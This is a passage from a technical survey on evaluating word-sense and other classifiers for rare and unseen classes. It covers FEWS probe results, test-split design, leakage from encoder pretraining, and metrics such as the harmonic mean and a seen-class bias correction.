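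Word-sense researchers often compare each word's most frequent sense with its less frequent senses. This tests whether a system can do more than always give the most common answer, but a sense's rank is a poor guide to how many examples it has. The second most common sense of a common word may have hundreds, while the most frequent sense of a rare word may have one. Gessler and Schneider (2021), in *BERT Has Uncommon Sense*, therefore used two measures: whether the word occurs more or less than 500 times, and whether the sense makes up more or less than a quarter of the word's uses. One of their rare senses is "on" as in being on a drug, which accounts for 14 of 1,728 uses. That is under 1%, but still far more examples than most senses in *FEWS* have. They also left out senses with fewer than five examples because the results would have been too noisy, so their rare bands contain no unseen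 senses.

### Balanced or natural frequencies

A test set can keep the frequencies of ordinary text or give every class the same weight. The WSD Evaluation Framework, the standard benchmark for word senses in English, keeps natural frequencies. Raganato and colleagues assembled it from five datasets from earlier competitions and converted them to the same version of WordNet. Its 7,253 labelled words come from running text, so it gives a fair estimate of how often a system would be right on similar text, but most of those words are used in common senses.

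Balanced test sets are better for measuring a classifier's performance on rare classes. *FEWS* has one test item per sense. ImageNet-LT has between 5 and 1,280 training images per class but 50 test images for each. This gives common and rare classes equal weight, as *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023) explains. A test set can also be balanced by band instead of by class. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* drew 50 hospital reports from each of its three bands, because a uniform sample would have consisted mostly of common codes.

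A balanced test set doesn't measure how often people will run into the failure in practice. Estimating that rate also requires knowing roughly how common each frequency band is in natural data, ideally from a separate random sample.

### Separate classes for development

If people choose settings such as the learning rate, the strength of weight decay or the number of training rounds by accuracy on the test classes, labelled examples of those classes influence the result, and the classes are no longer really unseen. Xian and colleagues therefore recommend separate validation classes that are in neither the training nor the test data. For a set of 200 bird species, they use 100 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. They also propose three ways to divide the species between training and validation, with the test species fixed, to check whether results depend on the division.

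The development set needs unseen classes as well as held-out examples of seen ones. Settings that work best for seen classes can work badly for unseen ones, and a rule for deciding when to predict an unseen class has to be tuned on some unseen classes. The zero-shot development split in *FEWS* provides 5,000. The WSD Evaluation Framework provides very few, because researchers normally use its smallest dataset, SemEval-2007, for development. SemEval-2007 has 455 labelled nouns and verbs with 375 different senses, only 50 of which are missing from SemCor.

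### Checking the sample size

The last step is to check whether each split is large enough. If a classifier has accuracy p on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The formula doesn't work when a classifier gets nothing right, as the *FEWS* probe did on unseen senses. In that case, one can use the highest true accuracy that would still give a 5% chance of zero correct answers on n items. This upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The table applies both formulas with one item per sense. The sense counts for the WSD Evaluation Framework are from Blevins and colleagues.

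| Zero-shot split | Unseen senses | Margin of error at 50% accuracy | Highest plausible accuracy after zero correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSD Evaluation Framework, development | 50 | ±14 points | 5.8% |
| WSD Evaluation Framework, test | 796 | ±3.5 points | 0.4% |
| *FEWS*, development or test | 5,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.06% |

With 50 senses, even a ten-point difference between two systems could easily be due to chance. The Framework's few-shot samples are similarly small. If few-shot senses are those with one to three examples in SemCor, the Framework has 67 in its development set and 761 in its test set, while *FEWS* has 4,529 and 4,603 by the same definition.

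Items of the same class add less information than independent items would, because a classifier tends to get them right or wrong together. One of Xian and colleagues' test sets has 7,924 images but only 12 unseen classes. For estimating how well a method handles unseen classes in general, the sample size is closer to 12.

### Near-duplicate classes

Even a carefully built split can leak information about its unseen classes, for example when classes overlap in meaning. Dictionaries often divide meanings so finely that people disagree about which sense applies. Gessler and Schneider tried SemCor but found the results hard to interpret because the labels often seemed inconsistent, so they switched to OntoNotes, whose makers had merged WordNet senses until annotators agreed well enough.

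When two senses of a word mean almost the same thing and only one has training examples, test scores on the unseen sense can be misleading. A system that compares sentences with glosses can do well on the unseen sense because it has learned nearly everything it needs from examples of the seen one, so it can look better at unseen classes than it is. An ordinary probe will pick the seen sense, which is scored as a mistake, so the probe can look worse than it is. The simplest remedy is to merge near-duplicate senses before splitting the data, or at least to keep them on the same side of the split.

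Overlap can also occur between datasets. Blevins and colleagues trained models on Wiktionary senses and tested them on WordNet senses that are missing from SemCor. They point out that the models may have seen closely related Wiktionary senses, although with different definitions.

The inputs can be near-duplicates too. A patient who returns to hospital may get a similar report each time, so Rios and Kavuluru made sure that no patient in MIMIC-III was in both the training and the test data.

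### Classes the encoder met in pretraining

A class can be new to the classifier even though the encoder was trained on examples of it. This doesn't help an ordinary probe, but it can raise the scores of few-shot classifiers and of methods that use class descriptions.

Xian and colleagues found this problem in several standard image tests. Researchers were using encoders trained to recognise 1,000 labelled classes from ImageNet, and some supposedly unseen test classes were among the 1,000. The overlap included 6 of the 10 test animals in the Animals with Attributes dataset (the giant panda and the hippopotamus among them), 7 of the 12 test classes in aPY (a set of everyday objects and animals), 6 of 72 types of scene and 1 of 50 bird species. Methods were more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the others. Xian and colleagues therefore chose the same number of new test classes from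 outside the 1,000.

On Animals with Attributes, all thirteen methods did worse on the new split, by 9 to 28 percentage points. On the birds, where only one species had overlapped, accuracy changed by less than 4 points in either direction. Both results would be expected if leakage had raised the old scores. The aPY results don't fit that explanation, because nine of the thirteen methods improved even though more than half of the old test classes had overlapped. A new split also changes which classes the methods have to recognise and how much training data is left, so the difference between the old and new scores does not measure leakage alone. In aPY, the number of training images fell from 12,695 to 5,932.

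The same problem turned up in video. Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021), in *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, compared three test sets with Kinetics-400, a labelled video collection that many encoders learn from. The overlap was 70 of 101 classes in UCF101, 29 of 51 in HMDB51 and 13 of 16 in Olympics. Matching the names was not enough to find it. For example, an encoder trained on Kinetics often labelled videos of "typing" as "using computer". Gowda and colleagues therefore looked for three kinds of overlap:

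- exact matches, such as archery
- classes that contain or belong to one another, such as "cricket shot" and "playing cricket"
- classes for which both the videos and the names pointed to the same Kinetics class, such as applying eye makeup and filling eyebrows

They moved all of these to the training side and dropped Olympics, which had only three classes left. "Pizza tossing" remained a test class because the Kinetics videos of making pizza don't show anyone tossing it.

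All six methods did worse on the new splits than on random splits of the same size, by 1.1 to 8.9 points. Gowda and colleagues attribute this to the overlap with Kinetics. But they also included three older methods because their hand-designed video features involve no pretraining, and these lost 5.6 to 8.4 points. So at least part of the drop probably has another cause, such as the remaining test classes being less similar to the training classes. However, a method whose encoder had been trained without the overlapping classes lost only 1.1 and 1.7 points, which does fit the overlap explanation.

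Retraining an encoder without the test classes takes a lot of compute. This can be avoided by using the encoder's own training classes as the seen classes and taking the unseen ones from elsewhere. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* notes that tests on the full ImageNet collection keep unseen classes out of the encoder's training data in this way, with the 1,000 pretraining classes as the seen classes and the unseen ones drawn from the roughly 20,000 others.

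### What "unseen" means for encoders trained on web data

These repairs work because ImageNet and Kinetics have a fixed list of labels. Encoders trained on text or captioned pictures from the web have no such list, and their training data may include the test sentences of *FEWS*, next to the correct definitions on Wiktionary. Even BERT, which is much older and trained on less text, seems to have learned something about how common different senses are. Blevins and colleagues suggest this is why a model trained only on *FEWS* did better on WordNet's most frequent senses than on the others.

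A test report should state that "unseen" means only that a class is absent from the classifier's labelled training examples. It should also name the encoder and describe what is known about its pretraining data.

If the pretraining data are public, one can count how often each class occurs in them. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) did this for models trained on captioned images. It found that accuracy on a concept rises roughly linearly as the number of pretraining examples grows exponentially, and that accuracy was clearly lower for concepts with a count of zero. This suggests sorting test classes by pretraining frequency as well as by the number of labelled examples. Counting is harder for word senses, because a search for "plant" in the sense of an actor placed in an audience also finds factories and garden plants. For commercial language models, counting is usually impossible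 because outsiders can't search the training data. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* sorts hospital codes by their frequency in the labelled training data, and notes that their frequency in the language models' pretraining data may differ.

Another option is to test on classes that are newer than the encoder's training data, such as codes or dictionary senses added later. There may not be many of these, and a recent dictionary entry doesn't prove that the sense was absent from the training data, because people often use a word in a new sense for years before a dictionary lists it.

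## What probes score on classes with no, one or a few examples

The difference in a linear probe's accuracy between the few-shot and zero-shot halves of the *FEWS* test set is an estimate of how much the first few examples of a class help. In Blevins and colleagues' results, the difference is 72 percentage points, partly because the few-shot half is easier for a probe than it looks.

### The FEWS experiment

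Blevins and colleagues trained the probe on the final-layer vectors of BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, for 100 passes through the standard training set. They tried four learning rates on the development set and kept the largest. A larger one might have raised the probe's few-shot score a little.

Blevins and colleagues compared the probe with other methods. The most-frequent-sense baseline always picks the sense the word had most often in the training data. Lesk, a method from 1986, uses no training data and picks the sense whose gloss shares the most words with the sentence. A variant of Lesk adds up pretrained word vectors for the sentence and for each gloss, then picks the gloss whose total is most similar to the sentence's. The bi-encoder uses two copies of BERT, one for sentences and one for glosses, and picks the gloss whose vector has the highest dot product with the word's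 vector. They trained one bi-encoder on *FEWS*, one on SemCor, and one on SemCor followed by *FEWS*.

| Method | Learns from *FEWS* examples | Uses glosses | Few-shot accuracy | Zero-shot accuracy | All test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-frequent-sense baseline | Yes | No | 51.46% | 0.00% | 25.73% |
| Linear probe | Yes | No | 72.14% | 0.00% | 36.07% |
| Lesk | No | Yes | 40.94% | 37.20% | 39.07% |
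| Lesk with word vectors | No | Yes | 44.08% | 38.98% | 41.53% |
| Bi-encoder, SemCor only | No | Yes | 57.94% | 56.84% | 57.39% |
| Bi-encoder, *FEWS* only | Yes | Yes | 79.06% | 66.48% | 72.77% |
| Bi-encoder, SemCor then *FEWS* | Yes | Yes | 78.88% | 67.08% | 72.98% |

Both methods that don't use glosses got every zero-shot item wrong. The probe beat Lesk, which only counts shared words, by 31 points on the few-shot items but lost to it by 37 points on the zero-shot items.

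### Why the score is exactly zero

The baseline must score zero, because it can only answer with senses from the training data. The probe's zero is odd, because it should have guessed correctly by chance on some of the 3,479 words that never occur in training. Even if each of these words had ten possible senses, the chance of guessing none correctly would be less than 1 in 10^150. When Blevins and colleagues retrained the probe on the extended training set, it again scored 0.00% on both sets.

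The instructions for the released code don't show how this happened. Blevins and Zettlemoyer published a script for their frozen probe, and Ecosyste.ms, a website that indexes open-source software, reproduces the instructions on its page *Gloss Informed Bi-encoders for WSD*. The instructions include commands for the WSD Evaluation Framework but none for *FEWS*, and they don't explain how the script treats senses without examples. Blevins and colleagues say they used this code for their bi-encoder, but not where the code for the probe came from.

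The probe probably had no fallback for words missing from training, because choosing a word's first dictionary sense would also have been right sometimes. The likely explanations are still that the output layer included only the senses in the training data, or that the scoring gave no credit for unseen senses.

In either case, the score of 0.00% doesn't measure how strongly training pushes down unseen senses, and it is little evidence of whether BERT's vectors distinguish those senses. But even with weights for every sense, the probe would probably still be far behind Lesk. It would gain about 6 points from lucky guesses on words missing from training, and it might get a few other items right when an unseen sense happened to score higher than the word's seen senses.

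### Are the zero-shot items harder?

The comparison between the two splits would mean less if the zero-shot items were much harder, for example because their sentences gave fewer clues. To estimate human accuracy, Blevins and colleagues had three native English speakers label the same 300 items from the development set, 150 from each split. The annotators didn't use the training data, so whether a sense appeared in it shouldn't have affected them. The table shows their average accuracy and that of the other methods on the same items.

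| | 150 few-shot items | 150 zero-shot items |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 80.44% | 79.87% |
| Bi-encoder, *FEWS* only | 80.66% | 65.33% |
| Linear probe | 67.33% | 0.00% |
| Lesk with word vectors | 48.67% | 43.33% |
| Most-frequent-sense baseline | 47.33% | 0.00% |
| Lesk | 41.33% | 35.33% |

People found the two splits about equally hard. With only 150 items in each, a difference of several points could have gone unnoticed, but the probe's scores differ by 67 points.

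The bi-encoder trained only on SemCor, and so on none of the *FEWS* examples, provides a similar check on far more items. Its accuracy differed by only 1.1 points between the two test splits, which have 5,000 items each. Lesk scored 3.7 points lower on the zero-shot split and its variant 5.1 points lower, possibly because the words in that split have more senses. So a difference in difficulty probably accounts for no more than about 5 of the 72 points the probe loses between the test splits.

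On the items the annotators labelled, the bi-encoder matched their accuracy for few-shot items but was 14.5 points behind for zero-shot items. Blevins and colleagues give this gap as 11.53 points, but they compare the annotators' accuracy on 150 items with the bi-encoder's accuracy on all 5,000 zero-shot items in the development set. Comparing them on the same items is cleaner, although the small sample leaves a margin of error of about 8 points on the bi-encoder's score.

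A model could score higher than the human accuracy of 80%. The three annotators scored 77.00%, 78.67% and 84.67% when graded against labels from Wiktionary's volunteers. Blevins and colleagues warn that these labels may contain errors, partly because fine distinctions between senses are subjective. Even professionals disagree about them. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers independently label difficult WordNet items. Their agreement was 0.537 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

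### Training on other senses

If a method can transfer what it learns from one sense to another, more training data should improve its accuracy on unseen senses even if none of the new examples belong to them. This can be tested with the extended *FEWS* training set, which adds 14,130 short examples by Wiktionary's editors and covers 8,463 more senses, none of which are in the zero-shot splits.

With the extra data, the bi-encoder's zero-shot accuracy rose by 1.46 points to 67.94% on the test set and by 0.52 points to 68.86% on the development set, while the probe stayed at 0.00% on both. The size of the bi-encoder's gain is uncertain, because each score has a margin of error of about 1.3 points and seems to come from a single training run. But we would expect some gain, because each new example helps the bi-encoder learn how glosses relate to sentences in general, including glosses that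 were not in the training data. In a probe, an example of one sense can only push the weights of an unseen sense away from that example.

The gain was larger on the WSD Evaluation Framework. When Blevins and colleagues trained the bi-encoder on *FEWS* before SemCor, its F1 score on senses missing from SemCor rose from 68.9 to 74.8. F1 equals accuracy if a system answers every item. Some of the gain may come from Wiktionary senses that closely resemble the missing WordNet ones. The overall F1 score hardly changed, falling from 79.0 to 78.8.

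### Why few-shot accuracy flatters the probe

On the few-shot items, the probe scores 72% and the bi-encoder 79%, but the probe has an easier task because it effectively chooses among fewer senses.

Suppose a word has five senses, and only two of them have training examples. When the word appears in a few-shot item, the correct answer must be one of those two. A probe that never predicts unseen senses chooses only between them, so random guessing would give it 50% accuracy. The bi-encoder can choose any of the five senses, so random guessing would give it 20%. If only one sense has training examples, the probe is right on every few-shot item for that word, whatever the sentence is.

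This advantage is large in *FEWS*, where the standard training set covers 52,928 senses of 30,450 words, or about 1.7 senses per word. Imagine a test with one item for each of these senses, and a program that guesses at random among a word's seen senses. A word with s seen senses has s items in the test, and the program gets 1/s of them right on average, which is one correct answer per word. Its expected accuracy is therefore

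number of words / number of seen senses = 30,450 / 52,928 ≈ 58%

The true figure for the few-shot split is probably somewhat lower, because its items come from senses with at least two quotations, and words with such senses probably have more seen senses than average. Even so, random guessing among seen senses should be right about half the time, compared with a little over 20% of the time for random guessing among all the candidates.

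The same calculation explains the score of the most-frequent-sense baseline. It always gives the same answer for a word, so in a test with one item per seen sense it also gets one item right per word. Its score of 51.46% is about what guessing among seen senses would give. The smaller number of options is enough to explain why the baseline beat Lesk on few-shot items. Blevins and colleagues suggest another reason, which may also be true, that the examples in *FEWS* are less evenly spread across senses than they had expected.

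Some of the probe's correct answers also required no disambiguation. If a word has only one seen sense, both the baseline and the probe automatically get its few-shot items right. Such items can make up at most 51% of the split, which is the baseline's score. If they made up 30%, the probe's accuracy on the remaining items would be (72 − 30) / 70, or 60%.

Restricting the bi-encoder to the seen senses on few-shot items would make the comparison fairer. This would remove only wrong options, so the bi-encoder's score could not fall, and its 7-point lead would stay the same or grow.

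The probe's few-shot accuracy fell slightly when it was trained on the extended set, from 72.14% to 71.72%, despite 16% more training examples. Blevins and colleagues attribute the drop to the different style of the editors' examples. Another possible reason is that the extended set gave the probe more seen senses to confuse for some words. But a difference of 0.42 points could easily be due to chance.

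### From one example per class to ten

The few-shot items in *FEWS* mix senses with one training example and senses with up to a dozen, so their overall score doesn't show how much each additional example contributes. To measure this, Blevins and Zettlemoyer removed examples from SemCor until no sense had more than 1, 3, 5 or 10. They trained a probe and a bi-encoder on each version and tested them all on the same items, from the WSD Evaluation Framework.

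Keeping one example per sense leaves only 15% of SemCor's examples. With this smaller training set, the probe's score fell much further than the bi-encoder's. Both improved with more examples, and the bi-encoder needed at most five per sense to roughly match the F1 score of 73.7 that the probe reached when trained on all of SemCor.

But some of the probe's drop at one example per sense is probably due to losing information about which senses are common, rather than to distinguishing the senses less well. When every sense has exactly one training example, the examples don't show which sense is common. That information helps on the Framework's test items, which come from running text, and always answering with the most frequent sense gets an F1 score of 65.5. The curves also don't include the step from zero examples to one. Senses missing from SemCor remain unseen throughout, and for words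 missing from SemCor the probe falls back on WordNet's first sense.

Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, used their dataset CoarseWSD-20, which contains Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns. Each noun has two to five senses, most of which are easy to tell apart, such as "bank" as a financial institution and as the side of a river. For each noun, they drew the same number of training sentences for every sense (1, 3, 10 or 30), and they used a measure that gives rare senses the same weight as common ones. They repeated this with three different samples and reported the average score and its standard deviation.

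They didn't test a linear probe on BERT's vectors, but one of their classifiers is closely related to it. It averages the frozen vectors of a sense's examples to get a centroid, and labels a new input with the sense whose centroid is most similar. To see the connection, consider a probe with K classes and n training examples for each, or N in total. If all its weights start at zero, the first training step gives

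w_k = (ηn / N) × centroid_k − (η / (NK)) × (sum of all training vectors)

The second term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. After one step, the probe chooses the class whose centroid has the largest dot product with the input. Further training moves the weights away from the centroids, but with only a few examples per class, the nearest-centroid scores are a reasonable guide to what a probe could achieve.

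The table shows the averages of the published scores for each of the 20 nouns. The scores are macro-F1, which gives every sense of a noun equal weight. The full training set has an average of 1,160 sentences per noun, unevenly divided among the senses.

| Classifier | 1 example per sense | 3 examples | 10 examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid, frozen BERT-base | 84.5 | 91.6 | 93.6 | 94.5 |
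| Fine-tuned BERT-base | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.9 | 95.2 |
| Linear classifier on word vectors that ignore context | 59.1 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 84.9 |

With one example per sense, the nearest-centroid classifier is within 10 points of its score on the full training set. Two more examples per sense close most of that gap. Fine-tuning does much worse with few examples, especially on rare senses, and overtakes the frozen encoder only on the full training set. When Loureiro and colleagues used 1% of the original training sentences, keeping the senses' natural frequencies, a fine-tuned BERT-large averaged an F1 score of 52.1 on each noun's rarest sense, compared with 91.6 for nearest centroid with the same encoder.

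The scores behind these averages depend heavily on which examples were sampled. For the nearest-centroid classifier, the standard deviation between samples was 5.9 points for a typical noun with one example per sense, 2.7 points with three and 1.0 point with ten. For "chair", which can mean a piece of furniture or the person who leads a committee, the score was 84.2 with a standard deviation of 11.6 when each sense had one example. With three examples per sense, the score was 94.5 and the standard deviation 0.5. Each standard deviation is imprecise because it comes from only three samples, but the spread clearly shrinks as examples are added.

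Fine-tuned models can vary even more. In three one-example runs for "bank", the fine-tuned model labelled 1%, 60% and 70% of the financial banks as river banks, while the nearest-centroid classifier did so for 2%, 0% and 0%. The sense that the fine-tuned model mislabels can also change with the training sample. In two of its runs for "apple", almost all the mistakes were on the same sense, either the fruit or the company, and in the third run almost all were on the other.

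A one-example experiment on one word is therefore weak evidence. *FEWS* avoids much of this problem because its few-shot score averages over 5,000 senses, so lucky and unlucky training sentences largely balance out.

Some nouns also need more than one or two examples. "Pound" as a weight or a currency scored 55.1 with one example per sense and 81.2 with three. "Bass" still scored only 71.2 with ten. Its senses are a guitar, a singing voice and a double bass, which often appear in similar sentences. People got only 90% of a sample right for "bass", compared with at least 96% for every other noun except "club".

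The scores on CoarseWSD-20 are much higher than we should expect on a dataset like *FEWS*, with its many fine distinctions. But they show that one labelled sentence can be enough for a classifier to recognise a sense fairly well. A sense with no labelled sentences has no centroid to compare the input with.

### When the training split removes every example

Researchers can easily create a zero-shot test by accident and then blame the encoder for the result. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2024) trained linear probes on the outputs of different parts of BERT's layers to find where the model encodes word senses. The probes did very poorly on one of the datasets, a subset with a single sentence for each sense.

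They discuss several possible reasons for the poor results on their longer sentences, including that BERT learned from books while the test sentences came from news articles, that its vectors share a common direction, and that a linear classifier might be unable to extract the senses. But they also describe an ordinary 80–20 split into training and test data. With one sentence per sense, every test sentence would belong to a sense with no training example. The probes could fail on all of them even if BERT's vectors separated the senses perfectly, so the poor results are not evidence that the encoder lacks the information.

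Counting the training examples for each test class would reveal this problem before anyone trained a probe. With two sentences per sense, putting one in the training set and the other in the test set would show how well the probe learns from a single example.

### Document labels

The scores above are all for word senses, but the same calculation can predict what would happen with document labels. EURLEX57K and MIMIC-III, the collections of EU laws and hospital reports, both contain labels without training examples. Because a document can have several labels, classifiers usually give each label its own yes-or-no probability instead of using softmax. This probability is the sigmoid of the score:

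probability of label k = 1 / (1 + exp(−score_k))

With this as p_k, a training step has the same form as with softmax, and a label without training documents again gets only pushes. But the pushes start out much stronger, because if all scores start at zero, each label has a probability of 1/2, whereas a softmax over EURLEX57K's 4,271 topics would give each one 1/4,271.

A linear probe on a frozen encoder should therefore rank unseen topics below most others, even for documents about those topics. Its score on them might not be exactly zero, because an unseen topic could still rank above some seen ones. A useful experiment would count how often the correct unseen topic is among the probe's five or ten highest-ranked labels, and compare this with the count for a method that uses the topics' names or descriptions.

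### Newer language models

The BERT scores are from 2020 and 2021, and current systems are much better at telling word senses apart. Philippov and colleagues tested 57 language models on a corrected set of WordNet items, giving each model a list of possible senses to choose from. The best model got 95.6% right. The researchers also trained a bi-encoder with 298 million weights. Its F1 score on the WSD Evaluation Framework was 83.6, compared with 79.0 for the 2020 bi-encoder and 73.7 for the 2020 probe.

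Some of this progress comes from better labels. Philippov and colleagues had recent language models relabel SemCor, then retrained three older systems on the new labels, including the 2020 bi-encoder. With no other changes, the systems' scores rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. Errors in the training data had therefore lowered these systems' scores, and may also have lowered the score of a probe trained on SemCor.

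Small language models also do well on *FEWS* itself. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026), in *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs*, fine-tuned eight models with up to about 4 billion weights. In their reasoning set-ups, a model receives a sentence and the possible senses of one of its words, and works through the clues in the sentence before choosing a sense. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen-3-4B did better on *FEWS* than the earlier systems in the paper's comparison, and handled unseen senses well.

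We can't infer from these results how a linear probe on a newer encoder would perform, because the language models receive the possible senses in the prompt and the bi-encoder receives their glosses. Both therefore have information about senses that are missing from the training data. A better encoder might raise a probe's accuracy on few-shot items by separating the senses more clearly, but it can't make up for the lack of training examples for unseen senses.

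## How to read the scores: averages, fallback answers and bias towards seen classes

Researchers often sum up a classifier in one number, its accuracy on the whole test set. If a share u of the test items belong to unseen classes, this number is a weighted average of two others:

overall accuracy = (1 − u) × accuracy on seen classes + u × accuracy on unseen classes

If a probe never predicts an unseen class, the second term is zero, so its overall accuracy can't exceed 1 − u even if it gets every seen-class item right. In the *FEWS* test set u is 50%, so the limit is low enough to be obvious. The table shows what the *FEWS* probe and the bi-encoder trained on *FEWS* would score if the mix of seen and unseen items changed but their accuracy on each group stayed the same.

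| Share of unseen-class items | Limit for a probe that never predicts them | *FEWS* probe | *FEWS* bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 70.7% | 78.8% |
| 20% | 80% | 57.7% | 76.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 36.1% | 72.8% |

When 2% of the items belong to unseen classes, the probe trails the bi-encoder by 8.1 points, and only 1.3 of these come from the unseen classes. A reader couldn't tell from the two totals that one of the systems fails completely on some classes.

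The worse system can get the higher total. If unseen classes make up 2% of the test items, one point of accuracy on seen classes counts as much as 49 points on unseen ones. A probe that gets 95% of seen-class items right and every unseen-class item wrong would score 93.1%, while a classifier with 93% accuracy on seen classes and 60% on unseen ones would score 92.3%.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer also trained a version of their bi-encoder in which rare senses of a word counted as much as common ones. Its F1 score on senses missing from the training data rose from 68.9 to 71.8, but its overall score fell from 79.0 to 77.6 because it did worse on the most frequent senses. Anyone choosing between the two versions by overall score would reject the one that handles unseen senses better.

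Averaging by class instead of by item helps only a little. Xian and colleagues compute the accuracy for each class and then average across classes, so that common classes don't dominate. For one method on Animals with Attributes, this lowered the score from 84.7% to 82.0%. But the limit still applies, with u now the share of classes that are unseen. The dataset has 40 seen classes and 10 unseen ones, so a probe could reach 80% without ever predicting an unseen class.

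### When a fallback supplies the answer

Separate scores for unseen classes can also mislead, because the classifier may not have produced the answers. The probe that Blevins and Zettlemoyer trained on SemCor got an F1 score of 53.6 on senses missing from SemCor, while the *FEWS* probe got 0.00% on unseen senses. The SemCor probe probably scored higher mainly because it falls back to WordNet's first sense for words that never occur in SemCor. The table compares this probe with a system that always gives WordNet's first sense.

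| F1 score | All items | Most frequent senses | Other senses | Words not in SemCor | Senses not in SemCor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet's first sense | 65.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 84.9 | 53.9 |
| Probe with fallback | 73.7 | 94.9 | 37.0 | 84.9 | 53.6 |
| Bi-encoder | 79.0 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 91.2 | 68.9 |

On words that aren't in SemCor, the first two rows must have the same score because both systems follow the same rule. The rule scores well on these words, probably because such rare words tend to have few senses.

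The last column covers these words and also the missing senses of words that do occur in SemCor. The probe makes its own choice only for the second group, and it may have got all of those items wrong. If 63% of the items in this column were words not in SemCor, the fallback's correct answers on them would account for the whole score of 53.6. Either way, the probe did no better on unseen senses than the rule alone, so its lead of 8.5 points on all items comes entirely from senses it saw in training.

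The other columns show how much the overall score of 73.7 depends on common senses. Always choosing the first sense scores 65.2 on all items, so the most frequent sense must be correct for about 65% of them. Roughly 60 of the probe's 73.7 points come from these items, and it gets little more than a third of the rest right.

A fallback is often sensible in practice, since a good guess is more useful than no answer. But a test report should give the classifier's scores with and without the fallback, the score of the fallback alone on the same items, and the number of items the fallback answered.

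For the score without the fallback, unanswered items should count as wrong. F1 is too lenient here because it is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answered items and accuracy on all items. A system that answers 60% of the items and gets 80% of those right has an F1 of 60%, although it is right on only 48% of all items.

### Choosing among unseen classes or among all classes

A score on unseen classes also depends on which answers the classifier can choose from. A conventional zero-shot test allows only unseen classes as answers, while the generalised test described earlier allows all classes.

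Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, measured how much this matters. They tested several methods that recognise unseen classes from lists of attributes, such as an animal's colour and shape, using image vectors from a pretrained network. One method, SynC, builds each class's weight vector from its attributes, and they tried it with two training losses. The table shows accuracy on images of unseen classes.

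| Method | Animals, unseen classes only | Animals, all classes | Birds, unseen classes only | Birds, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 51.1% | 2.4% | 38.8% | 4.0% |
| IAP | 56.3% | 1.7% | 36.5% | 1.0% |
| ConSE | 63.7% | 9.5% | 35.8% | 1.8% |
| SynC, first loss | 70.1% | 0.3% | 53.0% | 8.4% |
| SynC, second loss | 73.4% | 0.4% | 54.4% | 13.2% |

The best method's accuracy on unseen animal classes fell from 73.4% to 0.4% when it could also choose seen classes. Having more options explains only a small part of this drop. Accuracy on seen classes fell by at most one point when unseen classes were added as possible answers, so almost all the confusion between the two groups comes from labelling unseen classes as seen ones.

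This seen-class bias has a different cause from the failure of an ordinary probe. SynC makes its weight vectors for unseen classes from attributes, so training doesn't lower their scores individually. But as Chao and colleagues point out, the classifiers for seen classes are trained without any examples of unseen classes to reject. The tiger's weight vector, for instance, was never trained to give a low score to a picture of a leopard, so it can score higher on leopards than the leopard's own vector does, even if the leopard's vector scores higher than those of all the other unseen animals.

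The generalised test is the natural choice for word senses because a dictionary user doesn't know in advance whether the right sense had training examples. *FEWS* also uses this test, since the seen senses of a word remain possible answers in its zero-shot split.

### The harmonic mean

Xian and colleagues recommend combining accuracy on seen classes, s, and accuracy on unseen classes, a, in a harmonic mean:

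H = 2 × s × a / (s + a)

Both accuracies should come from the generalised test. If either is zero, so is H, and if one is very small, H is at most about twice as large. For the *FEWS* probe, the ordinary average of the two accuracies is 36.1%, but the harmonic mean is 0. The bi-encoder's accuracies of 79.06% and 66.48% give a harmonic mean of about 72.2%. Xian and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because high accuracy on seen classes alone can raise an ordinary average a lot. On the animals, for example, the better version of SynC had 81.0% on seen classes and 0.4% on unseen ones, which gives an ordinary average of 40.7% and a harmonic mean of 0.8%.

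The harmonic mean still loses information. A classifier with 60% accuracy on both groups and one with 90% on one group and 45% on the other both get an H of 60%, although they would suit different uses. H also doesn't estimate how often a classifier will be right in practice, because that depends on how common unseen classes are. Reports should therefore give the two accuracies as well. In their handwriting work, Chew and colleagues also report the lower of the two, which is easier to interpret.

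### Subtracting a constant from the seen classes

Chao and colleagues proposed a simple correction for seen-class bias. Before choosing the class with the highest score, one subtracts the same constant, γ, from the score of every seen class:

corrected score of class k = score_k − γ if class k is seen, and score_k otherwise

When γ is zero, the predictions don't change. With a very large γ, the classifier chooses only among unseen classes, and with a very negative γ, only among seen classes. Plotting accuracy on seen classes against accuracy on unseen classes for many values in between gives a curve. The area under this curve summarises all the trade-offs between the two accuracies, and would be 1 for a perfect classifier.

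On the animals, the better version of SynC reached an area of 0.583. Chao and colleagues also tested two methods that first check whether an image looks unlike the seen classes, then choose a class from either the seen or the unseen group. With the same SynC scores, these methods reached only 0.424 and 0.373. Chao and colleagues think this is probably because the methods model the seen classes as a single group and ignore the differences between them.

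The value of γ has to come from somewhere other than the test set. Chao and colleagues describe a way to imitate the generalised test with training data, which they use to tune their models:

1. Divide the seen classes into five groups, and set aside 20% of the examples in each group.
2. Train on the remaining examples of four groups.
3. Test on the examples set aside from those four groups, which stand in for seen classes, and on examples from the fifth group, which stands in for unseen ones.
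4. Repeat until each group has been the fifth, and average the results.

One can then choose the γ that gives the best harmonic mean in these trials. If the share of unseen-class items in real use is known, it's better to choose the γ with the highest expected overall accuracy.

### When the correction helps

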